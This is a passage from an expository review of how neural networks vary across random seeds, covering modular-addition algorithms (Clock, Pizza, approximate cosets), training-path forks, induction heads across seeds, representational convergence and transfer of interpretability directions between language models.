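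On the original question-formation data, every run first reached 0%, which means it followed the linear rule. The runs then separated. Many swung widely between the linear and hierarchical rules, and some kept doing so even as the learning rate fell. A histogram from early in training would therefore have one peak at 0%, and a second would appear later, as the waiting-time model predicts. But many runs returned to the linear rule after leaving it, which the model assumes never happens.

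Runs were more stable when one type of sentence dominated the training data, and they oscillated more when the mixture was balanced. Qin and colleagues also varied the number of distinct sentence structures in the hierarchy-inducing sentences. With at least 50 structures, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. With 5 to 20, they tended to oscillate. With fewer than five, they were stable again but followed neither rule consistently, applying the hierarchical rule to structures like those in the training data and doing no better than chance on very different ones. A network's score can therefore be stable even if the network hasn't settled on a general rule.

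For an oscillating run, the final score depends partly on when training stops. Interpretability researchers who study its last checkpoint might find a different rule than if they had studied one saved 2,000 steps earlier. Comparing several late checkpoints would expose this problem with little extra work.

### Different paths to the same result

In other experiments, runs take different paths but end with similar performance. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained 40 networks on each of several tasks and tracked 14 simple statistics of the weights, such as average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics. Such a model assumes that a process moves between a few unobserved states, each producing measurements with its own typical values. The fitted states and the moves between them form a map of training.

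On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, all 40 runs followed the same path through the map. On modular addition, where a network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113, some runs went straight from the initial state to the state in which they solved the task, while others passed through one or two more states and took thousands of epochs longer. Hu and colleagues call an extra state a detour if some runs skip it and runs that spend more time in it tend to solve the task later.

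The share of time a run spent in each state accounted for 97.7% of the variance in how long modular addition took to learn, compared with 9.4% on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues calculated the higher figure from complete runs, and a run that succeeds late necessarily spends longer in the states before success, so the figure doesn't show that learning time can be predicted in advance. The forks are more informative because they appeared soon after training started.

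Hu and colleagues could also create and remove the forks. When they removed two stabilizing components from the CIFAR-100 network, 12 of the 40 runs passed through a slow state. Runs on that route took about 7,260 steps to reach the target accuracy, compared with 3,530 on the fast route. A researcher who stopped all runs at 5,000 steps might have reported two groups. For modular addition, adding a normalization layer and using smaller batches made learning about 30 times faster, and the differences between seeds disappeared. Slow groups of this kind evidently depend on the training recipe and not only on the task.

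### Why the starting weights matter

The clearest theory of luck in training concerns a puzzle with n switches, of which k control a light. Each of the k switches changes the light whenever someone flips it, and the network has to work out which k they are from examples. Knowing some of them gives no partial credit, because any smaller set of switches is uncorrelated with the light. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a limit on how easily gradient descent can solve this. Rearranged, it states that for at least one choice of the k switches,

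chance of learning anything ≤ 2rt / (τ² × C(n, k))

Here r is the number of weights, t the number of training steps, τ the error in the gradients, and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k switches out of n. Reducing the error to τ takes roughly 1/τ² examples. The limit therefore rises in proportion to network size, training time and amount of data, and a run that is short of all three can succeed only by luck. The proof assumes worst-case gradient errors, so ordinary training may do better.

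Edelman and colleagues also explain why some networks are lucky. In one version of their network, each neuron starts with connections to s of the n switches, chosen at random. The probability that these include all k switches that matter is roughly (s/n)^k, and a neuron that has all k needs far fewer examples to identify them. With 40 switches, four that matter and 11 connections per neuron, the exact probability is 0.36%. At least one neuron has all four in 30% of networks with 100 neurons, 66% with 300 and 97% with 1,000. This resembles the argument that larger language models succeed more often because they have more attention heads.

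In the experiments, with 50 trials for each combination of width and dataset size, wider networks succeeded more often and in fewer steps. Luck can therefore affect both whether a run succeeds and how long it takes. A slow run may have started without a lucky neuron, in which case its waiting time varies randomly across seeds but is largely determined by its starting weights.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) provides an even more direct link between start and outcome. Each neuron in its model begins with a mixture of waves of different frequencies, and one frequency comes to dominate. Under the theory's simplifying assumptions, the winner is the frequency whose waves were closest to alignment at the start:

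k* = the k that minimizes min(Dₖ, 2π − Dₖ)

Dₖ is the initial phase difference for frequency k, measured as an angle. Training never changes the ranking, so the starting weights are enough to predict which frequency wins. This difference between runs is permanent, but it need not produce groups with different scores, because networks can add correctly with different frequencies.

Neither theory covers fine-tuned BERT, where runs share nearly all their starting weights. The best clue there is an experiment in which Juneja and colleagues trained the classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network. Training only the classifier has a single basin, so all runs should reach nearly the same classifier before the other weights change. The clusters largely disappeared, although one slight outlier remained. The classifier's random initialization was therefore probably an important reason the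 runs separated, even though the classifier contained only a tiny fraction of BERT's weights.

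## When two networks count as having the same mechanism

Two networks can add modulo 13 using different frequencies and both be right on all 169 possible pairs of numbers. There are no other inputs on which their answers could differ, so any remaining difference is in the mechanism, the computation between input and output. Whether the networks share a mechanism depends on how finely one describes that computation, and researchers who examined the same kinds of network have reached opposite conclusions.

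### Numbers on a circle

Adding 9 and 8 modulo 13 gives 4, the remainder of 17 after division by 13. Trained networks usually store the numbers as points on circles, like the hours on a clock face. The embedding of a number a, which is the list of weights that represents it at the input, then contains the coordinates

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πf/n

Here n is the modulus (13 in this example), and the frequency f is the number of times the sequence 0, 1, 2, … winds around the circle. At f = 1, the 13 numbers are in their usual order. At f = 2, the number x is in slot 2x modulo 13, so 2 is in slot 4 and 8 is next to it in slot 3. Most networks use several frequencies at once, each with its own circle.

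### Clock multiplies

Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small Transformer and concluded that it added the two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm Clock. The network has coordinates and not angles, so it needs two identities from trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

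If a = 2, b = 8 and f = 1, then 2 has coordinates (0.57, 0.82) and 8 has coordinates (−0.75, −0.66). The identities give (0.12, −0.99), which is the position of 10.

The network then gives every candidate answer c a raw score, called a logit, and chooses the highest. It multiplies the coordinates of the sum by those of c and adds the results:

logit(c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc = cos w(a+b−c)

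The correct answer, 10, scores 1, and its neighbours 9 and 11 score 0.89.

Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Ordinary layers mostly add up weighted inputs, but attention can multiply, because it scales the information from each token by a number that depends on the tokens. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected Clock in networks where attention does much of the computation.

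### Pizza averages

The other algorithm, Pizza, starts from the point halfway between the two embeddings:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify that line. This is like identifying which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint, hence the algorithm's name.

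Two obstacles remain. The line's angle is half the angle of the answer, and the midpoint can be on either side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems, because

|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

The approximation is never off by more than 0.17. Ordinary layers can compute absolute values easily, since |x| = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0). Subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates gives roughly |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b). Doing the same with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The last step is the same as in Clock, and the result is

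logit(c) = |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c)

The first factor is Pizza's weakness because it is small when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For 2 and 8, the factor is 0.12 at f = 1 but 0.97 at f = 2, where the two numbers are neighbours. The table shows the margin between 10, the correct answer, and the next-best answer.

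| Frequencies | Lead under Clock | Lead under Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| f = 2 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| both, added together | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Extra frequencies help both algorithms, because the wrong answers closest to the right one differ from circle to circle. On the first circle 10 sits between 9 and 11, and on the second it sits between 3 and 4. But Pizza depends on extra frequencies more, because on any one circle it barely works for some pairs of inputs. In one network Zhong and colleagues identified as Pizza, accuracy was 32.8% when only one circle was kept and 91.4% when three were kept. A network they identified as Clock had perfect accuracy with three.

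### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

These two networks were one-layer Transformers trained to add modulo 59. The Clock network had ordinary attention. The Pizza network's attention gave every token the same fixed weight, so it could not multiply inputs together.

Zhong and colleagues turned the formulas into two measurements. Under Pizza, the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b, and under Clock it does not. Distance irrelevance therefore compares two spreads:

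q = (average standard deviation of correct logits among pairs with the same a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs)

Pizza should give a low value, and the two networks had values of 0.17 and 0.85. With one circle isolated, the Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variance in the Pizza example's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

The second measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to a small change in E_a and to the same change in E_b. Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the effects should be identical, with a cosine similarity of 1. Under Clock, the similarity at a single frequency is cos w(a−b), which is −0.97 for a = 2 and b = 8 at f = 1. The Pizza example scored 99% and the Clock example 33%. The pure Clock formula averages to zero over all pairs, so the 33% was already a sign that the Clock example was also doing something else.

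### Settings and seeds

To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention:

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J

Zhong and colleagues trained many Transformers, each with a random α between 0 and 1 that set how much the network used its own attention pattern, M, rather than J, which gives every token a weight of one. At a width of 128, networks switched sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm as α rose. Wider networks switched at a higher α. The researchers attributed this to width strengthening the ordinary layers more than attention.

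Zhong and colleagues say that initialization matters too, but in this experiment they never repeated a recipe with a new seed. The seed may well decide the outcome close to the switch between algorithms, but the data don't show what share of seeds produce each algorithm at any setting. The nearest thing to a seed experiment is in an appendix, where they needed several tries to get a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention that had clean circles and met the definition of Pizza. They don't report what the other tries produced.

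The comparison also leaves out most networks, because Zhong and colleagues set aside those whose embeddings did not form clean circles (about two thirds of the one-layer Transformers and around 90% of the deeper ones). Among the rest, they suspected that some used Clock on certain circles and Pizza on others. The comparison is good evidence that architecture affects the mechanism, but it doesn't show that networks fall into two separate groups across seeds.

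### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a few small remainders can identify a large number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

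The theorem requires a modulus that splits into factors with no common divisor, so it doesn't apply to 13 or 59, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore replace exact remainders with neighbourhoods on the circles, which they call approximate cosets. When the network adds 2 and 8, some neurons at f = 1 respond to 9, 10 and 11, which are neighbours on the first circle. Some neurons at f = 2 respond to 3, 10 and 4, which are neighbours on the second circle, so only 10 is in both sets. Roughly log n random frequencies, or about four for n = 59, are enough to separate the right answer from the others, according to a partly heuristic calculation.

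McCracken and colleagues used far larger samples than earlier work, training 500 networks for each combination of architecture and width at n = 59. A simple wave in each of the two numbers described the input to most first-layer neurons well, and the fit improved with width. In another test, they replaced neurons with their fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% over much of a grid of learning rates and weight decays, with ten seeds at each point. In deeper Transformers, the later layers also needed waves in the sum a + b.

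This account redescribes the difference between Clock and Pizza without removing it. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures, so they still differ at the level of the program. The template is also very broad. The proof covers any neuron whose response is a sine wave, so a network of such neurons could hardly fail to fit the template.

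In an experiment with n = 66, all the architectures favoured the same kind of frequency across 5,000 networks. Because 66 is composite, some frequencies divide the numbers into exact remainder classes and others only into approximate neighbourhoods, and the networks favoured the exact kind. The definition of the template doesn't require that preference, so the architectures have more in common than the definition alone implies.

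### Whether attention multiplies at all

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025) makes the stronger claim that the networks with ordinary attention were never running Clock. Mostly the same people wrote both replies, so the second is not independent support for the first.

The argument starts from what a first-layer neuron receives. In the simple form that the earlier reply had fitted, this is one wave in a plus one wave in b:

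N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ) = 2 cos((w(a−b) + φ − ψ)/2) cos((w(a+b) + φ + ψ)/2)

If the phases φ and ψ are equal, the neuron responds only to the midpoint of the two embeddings, as in the Pizza mechanism. Together, many such neurons trace out a flat disc. If the phases are unrelated, the neurons trace out a torus, the surface of a ring. Clock would instead produce a single wave in a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that Clock cannot occur under their assumptions, but those assumptions include the two-wave form, so ruling out Clock also requires the measurements.

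A neuron with equal phases responds most strongly where a = b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore trained 703 networks of each architecture and recorded where each neuron's response peaked. They compared the resulting distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is zero for identical distributions. The distance was 0.02–0.03 between fixed and ordinary attention, and 0.17–0.20 between either of these and a network that receives the two embeddings side by side.

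They also counted the holes in each layer's shape, using 100 seeds for each depth. A disc has no holes, a circle has one, and a torus has two separate loops and a hollow inside. Both kinds of attention mostly gave discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers. But hole counts don't measure size or proportion, and the method can miss a small hole.

The most direct evidence comes from the two example networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, including the supposed Clock, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the first-layer neurons examined, and the points formed a disc.

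That removes much, but not all, of the original difference, since Clock was a claim about what attention passes on and the measurements mostly contradict it. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the two older measurements on all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, the distributions for the two kinds of attention overlapped but were still clearly different. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also carried a wave in a + b. Attention apparently does multiply, but weakly, so the networks differ in degree. Zhong and colleagues also trained with far stronger weight decay, and the new samples covered only the two extremes of α.

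In the networks that receive the embeddings side by side, the phases φ and ψ are largely unrelated, so by the formula above each neuron has its weak spot at a different value of a − b. A large set of neurons has no weak spot in common, so such a network can show the output pattern of Clock without any multiplication by attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count it as the same mechanism, on the grounds that a disc is a flattened projection of a torus. Someone who cares about which inputs a network handles poorly could reasonably count it as a different mechanism.

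### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is an example of a group, which is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the set. When combining more than two members, the placement of brackets must not affect the result. One member must leave the others unchanged when combined with them, and every member must have an inverse that undoes it. Another example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

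Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all such tasks. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to every member a so that multiplying matrices mirrors combining members. An irreducible representation is one that does not split into smaller ones. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix of the combination of a and b.
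3. Score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹, which is largest when c is the right answer.

For addition modulo 13, the main irreducible representations are rotations, one for each frequency f, by w = 2πf/13 per unit added. The trace is then 2 cos w(a+b−c), twice the Clock logit.

Chughtai and colleagues examined one network trained on rearrangements of five objects. Two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and removing the rest of the logits left the loss unchanged. Across seeds and settings, networks used the same algorithm but differed in which representations they learned, how many, and in what order.

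Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of universality, the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features and circuits. The strong version holds that similar training always produces the same features and circuits. The weak version holds that networks share underlying principles but implement them with somewhat arbitrary features. They regard their results as compelling evidence for the weak version and against the strong one.

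Modular addition shows how much depends on the criterion:

| Criterion | Two Clocks with different frequencies | Clock and Pizza with the same frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | yes | yes |
| Same template (circles whose scores add up) | yes | yes |
| Same operations | yes | no |
| Same frequencies | no | yes |

The two Clock networks perform the same computation on different features. The Clock and Pizza networks share features but compute with them differently, so which pair is more alike depends on whether we compare features or computations.

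### When the interpreters differ

Dashiell Stander and colleagues soon challenged the case for one algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024). They reverse-engineered networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's team found circuits built on cosets and rejected the claim that networks multiply representation matrices. Cosets are equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, modulo 6, the numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 3 form the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Knowing which blocks contain a and b is enough to know which block contains a + b, and combining several such ways of dividing the group identifies the answer.

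The two accounts overlap more than this suggests. Every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and two odd ones combine into an even one. A neuron that separates even from odd rearrangements distinguishes two cosets, and it also computes the sign representation, which assigns +1 to even rearrangements and −1 to odd ones. The sign representation was one of the two in the network of Chughtai and colleagues.

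The other was the standard representation, where the same ambiguity arises. A neuron that responds only to where one object ends up distinguishes five cosets, and apart from a constant, its response lies within the standard representation. Finding these representations in a network therefore doesn't show which account is correct. A better test is whether a neuron gives the same response to every element of a coset, which the coset account predicts and matrix multiplication does not require.

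In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues later tried to join the two for group operations in general. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets appear in networks trained on any group. They tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutation groups, leaving the many groups in between to other work. Some of the same researchers have also studied networks trained on dihedral groups, the symmetries of regular polygons.

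At least part of the disagreement arose because the two teams described the same responses in different mathematical terms. It had looked like evidence that networks vary even when trained on the same task under the same conditions, as both teams' networks were. A smaller case comes from modular addition, where Zhong and colleagues plotted some embeddings as looping, irregular curves and left them as unexplained non-circular algorithms. McCracken and colleagues traced such curves to the plotting method, which had paired waves of different frequencies. Plotting waves of equal frequency against each other produced circles. This may not explain all the networks that Zhong and colleagues set aside, because their test for clean circles checked each wave separately.

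### Which representations a network learns

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why networks learn such features. It proves that, for a network with one hidden layer and any finite group, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where it has one) with probability one over the random starting weights.

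For modular addition, each neuron is equally likely to settle on any frequency. There are six frequencies modulo 13, since f and 13 − f give the same wave. A neuron almost always settles on the frequency that is strongest in it at the start, as in the theory of phase alignment from the last section. For groups where the order of multiplication matters, networks in experiments tended to learn representations with larger matrices. These representations tend to start out stronger because their matrices have more entries, and training amplifies the lead.

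The proof applies only when the neurons square their input, the training data contain every possible pair, and the network's outputs stay small while its features form. The convergence result is also for a simplified loss that stays close to the real one only for a limited time. The proof can't be used to decide between matrices and cosets, because a neuron that responds to the position of one object is a special case of the form it predicts.

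How random frequency selection affects universality depends on the architecture. If each neuron learns one of six frequencies at random, a network with a thousand neurons will almost certainly contain all six, whatever the seed. Strong universality would then hold for the network's set of frequencies, but not for individual neurons. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learn every frequency, but that adding trainable embeddings or more layers reduces the number to a handful. Modulo 59, there are 29 frequencies and 23,751 ways to choose four of them, so two runs that each learned four at random would almost never learn the same set.

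### Testing for a shared interpretation

If researchers can disagree about how a single network works, comparing their descriptions is a poor way to judge whether two networks share a mechanism. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test that doesn't require describing either mechanism. It starts from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

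The test, called Congruity, first makes variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should share the original's interpretation. It then measures how well a linear map can translate the internal activity of one network into that of another. If two networks share an interpretation, a network should be no closer to its own variants than to the other network. The score is

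Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In each of n rounds, the test checks for both networks whether the variant is at least as close as the rival, and s is the number of checks in which it is. The score is 1 if this holds in half the checks (s = n) and 0 if it holds in all of them (s = 2n).

Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on a task with known answers: deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and converted each into 100 networks. Networks from the same program scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score also reflects how different two methods are. In a first trial on language models, the test mostly agreed with circuits that other researchers had mapped.

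The test still depends on human choices. Someone has to identify a network's circuit before making variants that leave it intact. Sun and Toneva also show that equivalence is well defined only relative to a chosen level of abstraction.

They did not try modular addition, where that choice would decide the result. Over the 13 numbers, waves of frequency 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, so no linear map can translate one into the other. The variants would keep their original frequencies, because the frequencies are part of the circuit. Two Clocks with different frequencies would therefore probably score near 0, although they carry out the same steps. A researcher who regards frequency as a detail would first have to relabel the numbers in one network, replacing each x with 2x modulo 13, which turns the second circle into the first.

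## Which internal structures recur across seeds

Two networks that add with different frequencies apply the same algorithm to different features, so a structure can recur across seeds in one respect and vary in another. Trott distinguishes five respects in which parts of different networks can correspond. The list is inspired by neuroscience, where researchers classify cells by properties such as function, timing and connections, even though biological networks can do the same job in different ways.

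| Respect | Example of a claim about several networks |
|---|---|
| Function | All of them have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Time of appearance | These heads form after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Position | They are in the middle layers |
| Relation to other parts | They supply information to induction heads in a later layer |
| Place in weight space | Their weights lie in the same region |

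Trott requires two components to have at least the same function to count as the same. Induction heads are the most promising candidate for a structure that generalizes, because earlier studies found that they match in every respect except their position in weight space.

### Time of appearance

The best evidence for convergence is about timing. Trott studied previous-token heads in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), using 16 checkpoints per run. For a sentence of n tokens, a head's score is

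R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that the head gives to the previous token when processing token i. A head that looks only at the previous token scores 1. The sentences came from ten stories of about 1,000 words each.

Trott tracked the highest score in each network. It began to rise sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, whatever the seed or size. The curves of two networks of the same size but different seeds had a mean correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for networks of different sizes. In larger networks, the score rose slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher level.

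A correlation of 0.99 is informative, even though any two rising curves correlate to some extent. If one score jumped from 0 to 1 at the twelfth of 16 checkpoints and another at the thirteenth, their correlation would be only 0.86. Most seeds therefore probably changed between the same checkpoints. The checkpoints just before the rise are at steps 256, 512 and 1,000, so a difference of a few hundred steps could go unnoticed.

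Van der Wal and colleagues found similar regularity in the fifty PolyPythias runs. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict properties such as part of speech or sentiment from a network's internal state. The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, with little difference between seeds. So the networks came to contain similar information at similar times, though they may have stored it differently. The shared training recipe may explain part of this regularity, since internal states changed fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked.

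Agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions peaked at about 0.7 near training step 1,000, then fell to its final level of 0.5 by step 10,000. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the networks agreed early on because they all first chose the same wrong answers.

Timing was also less regular at the largest size. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model to statistics of the weights, as Hu and colleagues had done to study training paths. At 160 million parameters, every seed left the first state at step 2,000. At 410 million, seeds left it at step 18,000 on average, give or take 22,600, even excluding the two runs with loss spikes.

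Those two outlier runs took abnormal paths through the states long before their accuracy fell. The paths gave little useful warning, because reliably forecasting final accuracy took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. They do help with the earlier question of whether the two runs are extreme values or members of a second group. A regression of standardized accuracy on the paths assigns −0.57 to one outlier, −2.80 to the other, and between 0.29 and 0.49 to the remaining eight runs. The milder outlier is closer to the normal runs than to the other outlier, so the two look more like extreme values.

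### Function and relation to other parts

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared four seeds of a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Earlier work had identified what some of the heads do. The table lists these heads by their number within each layer.

| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Current-token head (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
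|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 4 | 5 | 6, 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 0, 3 | 6 | 1, 3 |

Every network has all three kinds of head, and the previous-token head is always in an earlier layer than the induction head. An induction head can find what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token because a previous-token head has already marked each position with the token before it. In a two-layer network, the previous-token head must therefore be in the first layer and the induction head in the second.

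Seeds 1 and 4 have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while seeds 2 and 3 have one of each. An ablation study could easily reach different conclusions depending on the seed, because disabling one induction head would probably do more damage in seed 2 than in seed 1, which has another induction head that could take over. Four seeds are too few to show whether the training recipe produces two distinct groups of networks.

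To compare the networks as wholes, Wang and colleagues measured how each head affects the prediction of each token. They made small random changes to a head's weights, with harmful changes less likely, and calculated its susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(rise in overall loss, loss on this token − overall loss)

If the value is negative, changes that damage the network overall are especially bad for this token, so the head probably helps predict it. If the value is positive, the head probably hinders the prediction. With 16 heads, each token gets 16 numbers, which Wang and colleagues used to draw a map that places tokens with similar numbers close together.

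The maps of all four seeds look much alike. Word endings lie along one side, repeated sequences lie along the other, and tokens that follow long runs of spaces stick out in what Wang and colleagues call a spacing fin. They describe this layout as a universal body plan. But the comparison was mostly visual, and in seed 1 a single direction accounts for 95% of the variation, so the similar overall shape is weak evidence. The second direction is better evidence, though it accounts for only 2.6% of the variation. The heads with the highest coefficients in it are the previous-token and current-token heads in the first layer and the induction heads in the second layer. The same pattern holds in the other three seeds, although the corresponding heads are numbered differently.

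The networks did not all develop this layout in the same way. In seeds 1 and 2, a cluster of spacing tokens separated from the rest of the map partway through training and later rejoined it. This did not happen in seeds 3 and 4, although both ended with a spacing fin. Wang and colleagues did not find out why.

The main exception to shared function across seeds is small models learning difficult skills, such as the smaller Pythia runs that never learned to copy a repeated string. Trott's results come from attention patterns alone, so they are weaker evidence about function than about timing. A head can attend to the previous token even if the rest of the network makes little use of the head's output.

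### Position

A head's number within its layer is arbitrary. All the heads in a layer receive the same input and the layer adds up their outputs, so swapping two heads doesn't change the result. The current-token head is number 6 in two of Wang's four seeds, but at least two of four seeds would match 59% of the time by chance. A claim such as "head 6 in the second layer is an induction head" is therefore about a single network.

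Layers have a meaningful order, but the depth of previous-token heads still varied across seeds. In Trott's 14-million-parameter networks, these heads tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4. Trott connects this with the bimodal results of Zhao and colleagues and suggests that training may have more than one attractor.

The evidence for two groups is weak because there were only nine seeds and layer numbers must be whole. If training tended to place the heads at a single depth between layers 3 and 4, they would also be split between those two layers. Heads in layers 2 and 5, with none in between, would be much clearer evidence of two groups. Positions matched even less well between model sizes, although attention to the previous token tended to peak in the middle layers.

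### Place in weight space

Trott's last category includes the geometry of a network's weights and of its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. Exact locations are unlikely to recur across seeds because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary, so researchers usually compare relations between inputs, such as whether two images with nearby activations in one network also have nearby activations in another.

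The boldest claim for convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of reality, even if they learn from different kinds of data. The main evidence was that larger models agree more about each input's nearest neighbours. For m inputs and k neighbours, the measure is

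overlap = (1/(mk)) × Σ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)|

where Nᴬ(i) and Nᴮ(i) are the k inputs closest to input i in models A and B.

Later studies disagreed. One found that after a correction for chance, the trend held for neighbours but largely disappeared for centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the distances between all inputs. Another found that the overlap fell sharply on larger test sets. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the conflict to measures of different strength. Suppose three images are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from a fourth in one model, and at distances 1, 2 and 30 in another. Both models rank the neighbours identically but differ in geometry, so they can agree perfectly on the neighbour measure but not on CKA.

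Test-set size matters for a similar reason. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 images but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so overlap in the larger set requires agreement on much finer distinctions. When Shi and colleagues increased k in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable. They attribute the loss of the CKA trend partly to how the correction handled comparisons across many layers, and they consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

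This debate is mostly about models trained with different recipes. Shi and colleagues also proposed a theory of which measures should agree across repeated runs. Its main predictions held in two simplified models, but several failed in other trained networks.

### Carrying an interpretation to another model

A more practical test of convergence is to find something in one model and use it in another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tried this with 11 language models from five families, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They transferred three interpretability tools, each a single direction in the space of a model's activations:

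- a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to its activations
- a correctness direction, which picks the right answer from several candidates
- a sentiment probe, which separates positive from negative reviews

For each of the 110 ordered pairs of models, they ran the same prompts through both and fitted a linear map from the activations of one to those of the other. They then used the map to carry the tool across. Success is the share of the effect of the receiving model's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

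recovery = (effect of carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of own tool − effect of no tool)

The table gives average recovery for refusal and for two tests of correctness (ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions). The sentiment column gives accuracy instead of recovery, and the models' own probes averaged 89.5% on that measure.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
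|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

With suitable prompts, the transferred tools worked about as well as the models' own. For refusal, 32 extra unlabeled prompts were enough, half harmful and half harmless. Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect, so the success was specific to the tools.

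Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failures to the map's training prompts, since a linear map can only learn how two models correspond along directions in which those prompts vary. Mathematics problems hardly vary in harmfulness, so a map fitted to them transfers almost none of the refusal direction. They measured coverage, meaning how much of each tool lay within the range of the map's data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Refusal recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. The ordinary prompts included 600 ARC questions, but these helped little on ARC because they lacked the candidate answers whose correctness the direction is meant to detect.

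This is strong evidence that quite different models represent some properties in corresponding ways, but weaker evidence about seeds. The "five seeds" in the study are new draws of the prompts, and each model comes from a single training run. If a tenth of the runs of some recipe lacked a refusal direction, the study would probably not show it. Armstrong and colleagues also excluded receiving models whose own tool barely worked, because recovery would be meaningless for them. This removed one of the 11 models for refusal and two for ARC. The recovery rates therefore measure how well a structure matches when both models have it, not how often it is present.

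The depth at which the refusal direction worked also varied. In nine of the ten receiving models, it worked halfway through the layers. In the tenth, the largest Qwen model, it had no effect there and worked only three quarters of the way through. Armstrong and colleagues have not tested whether circuits transfer.

### One setting, three kinds of picture

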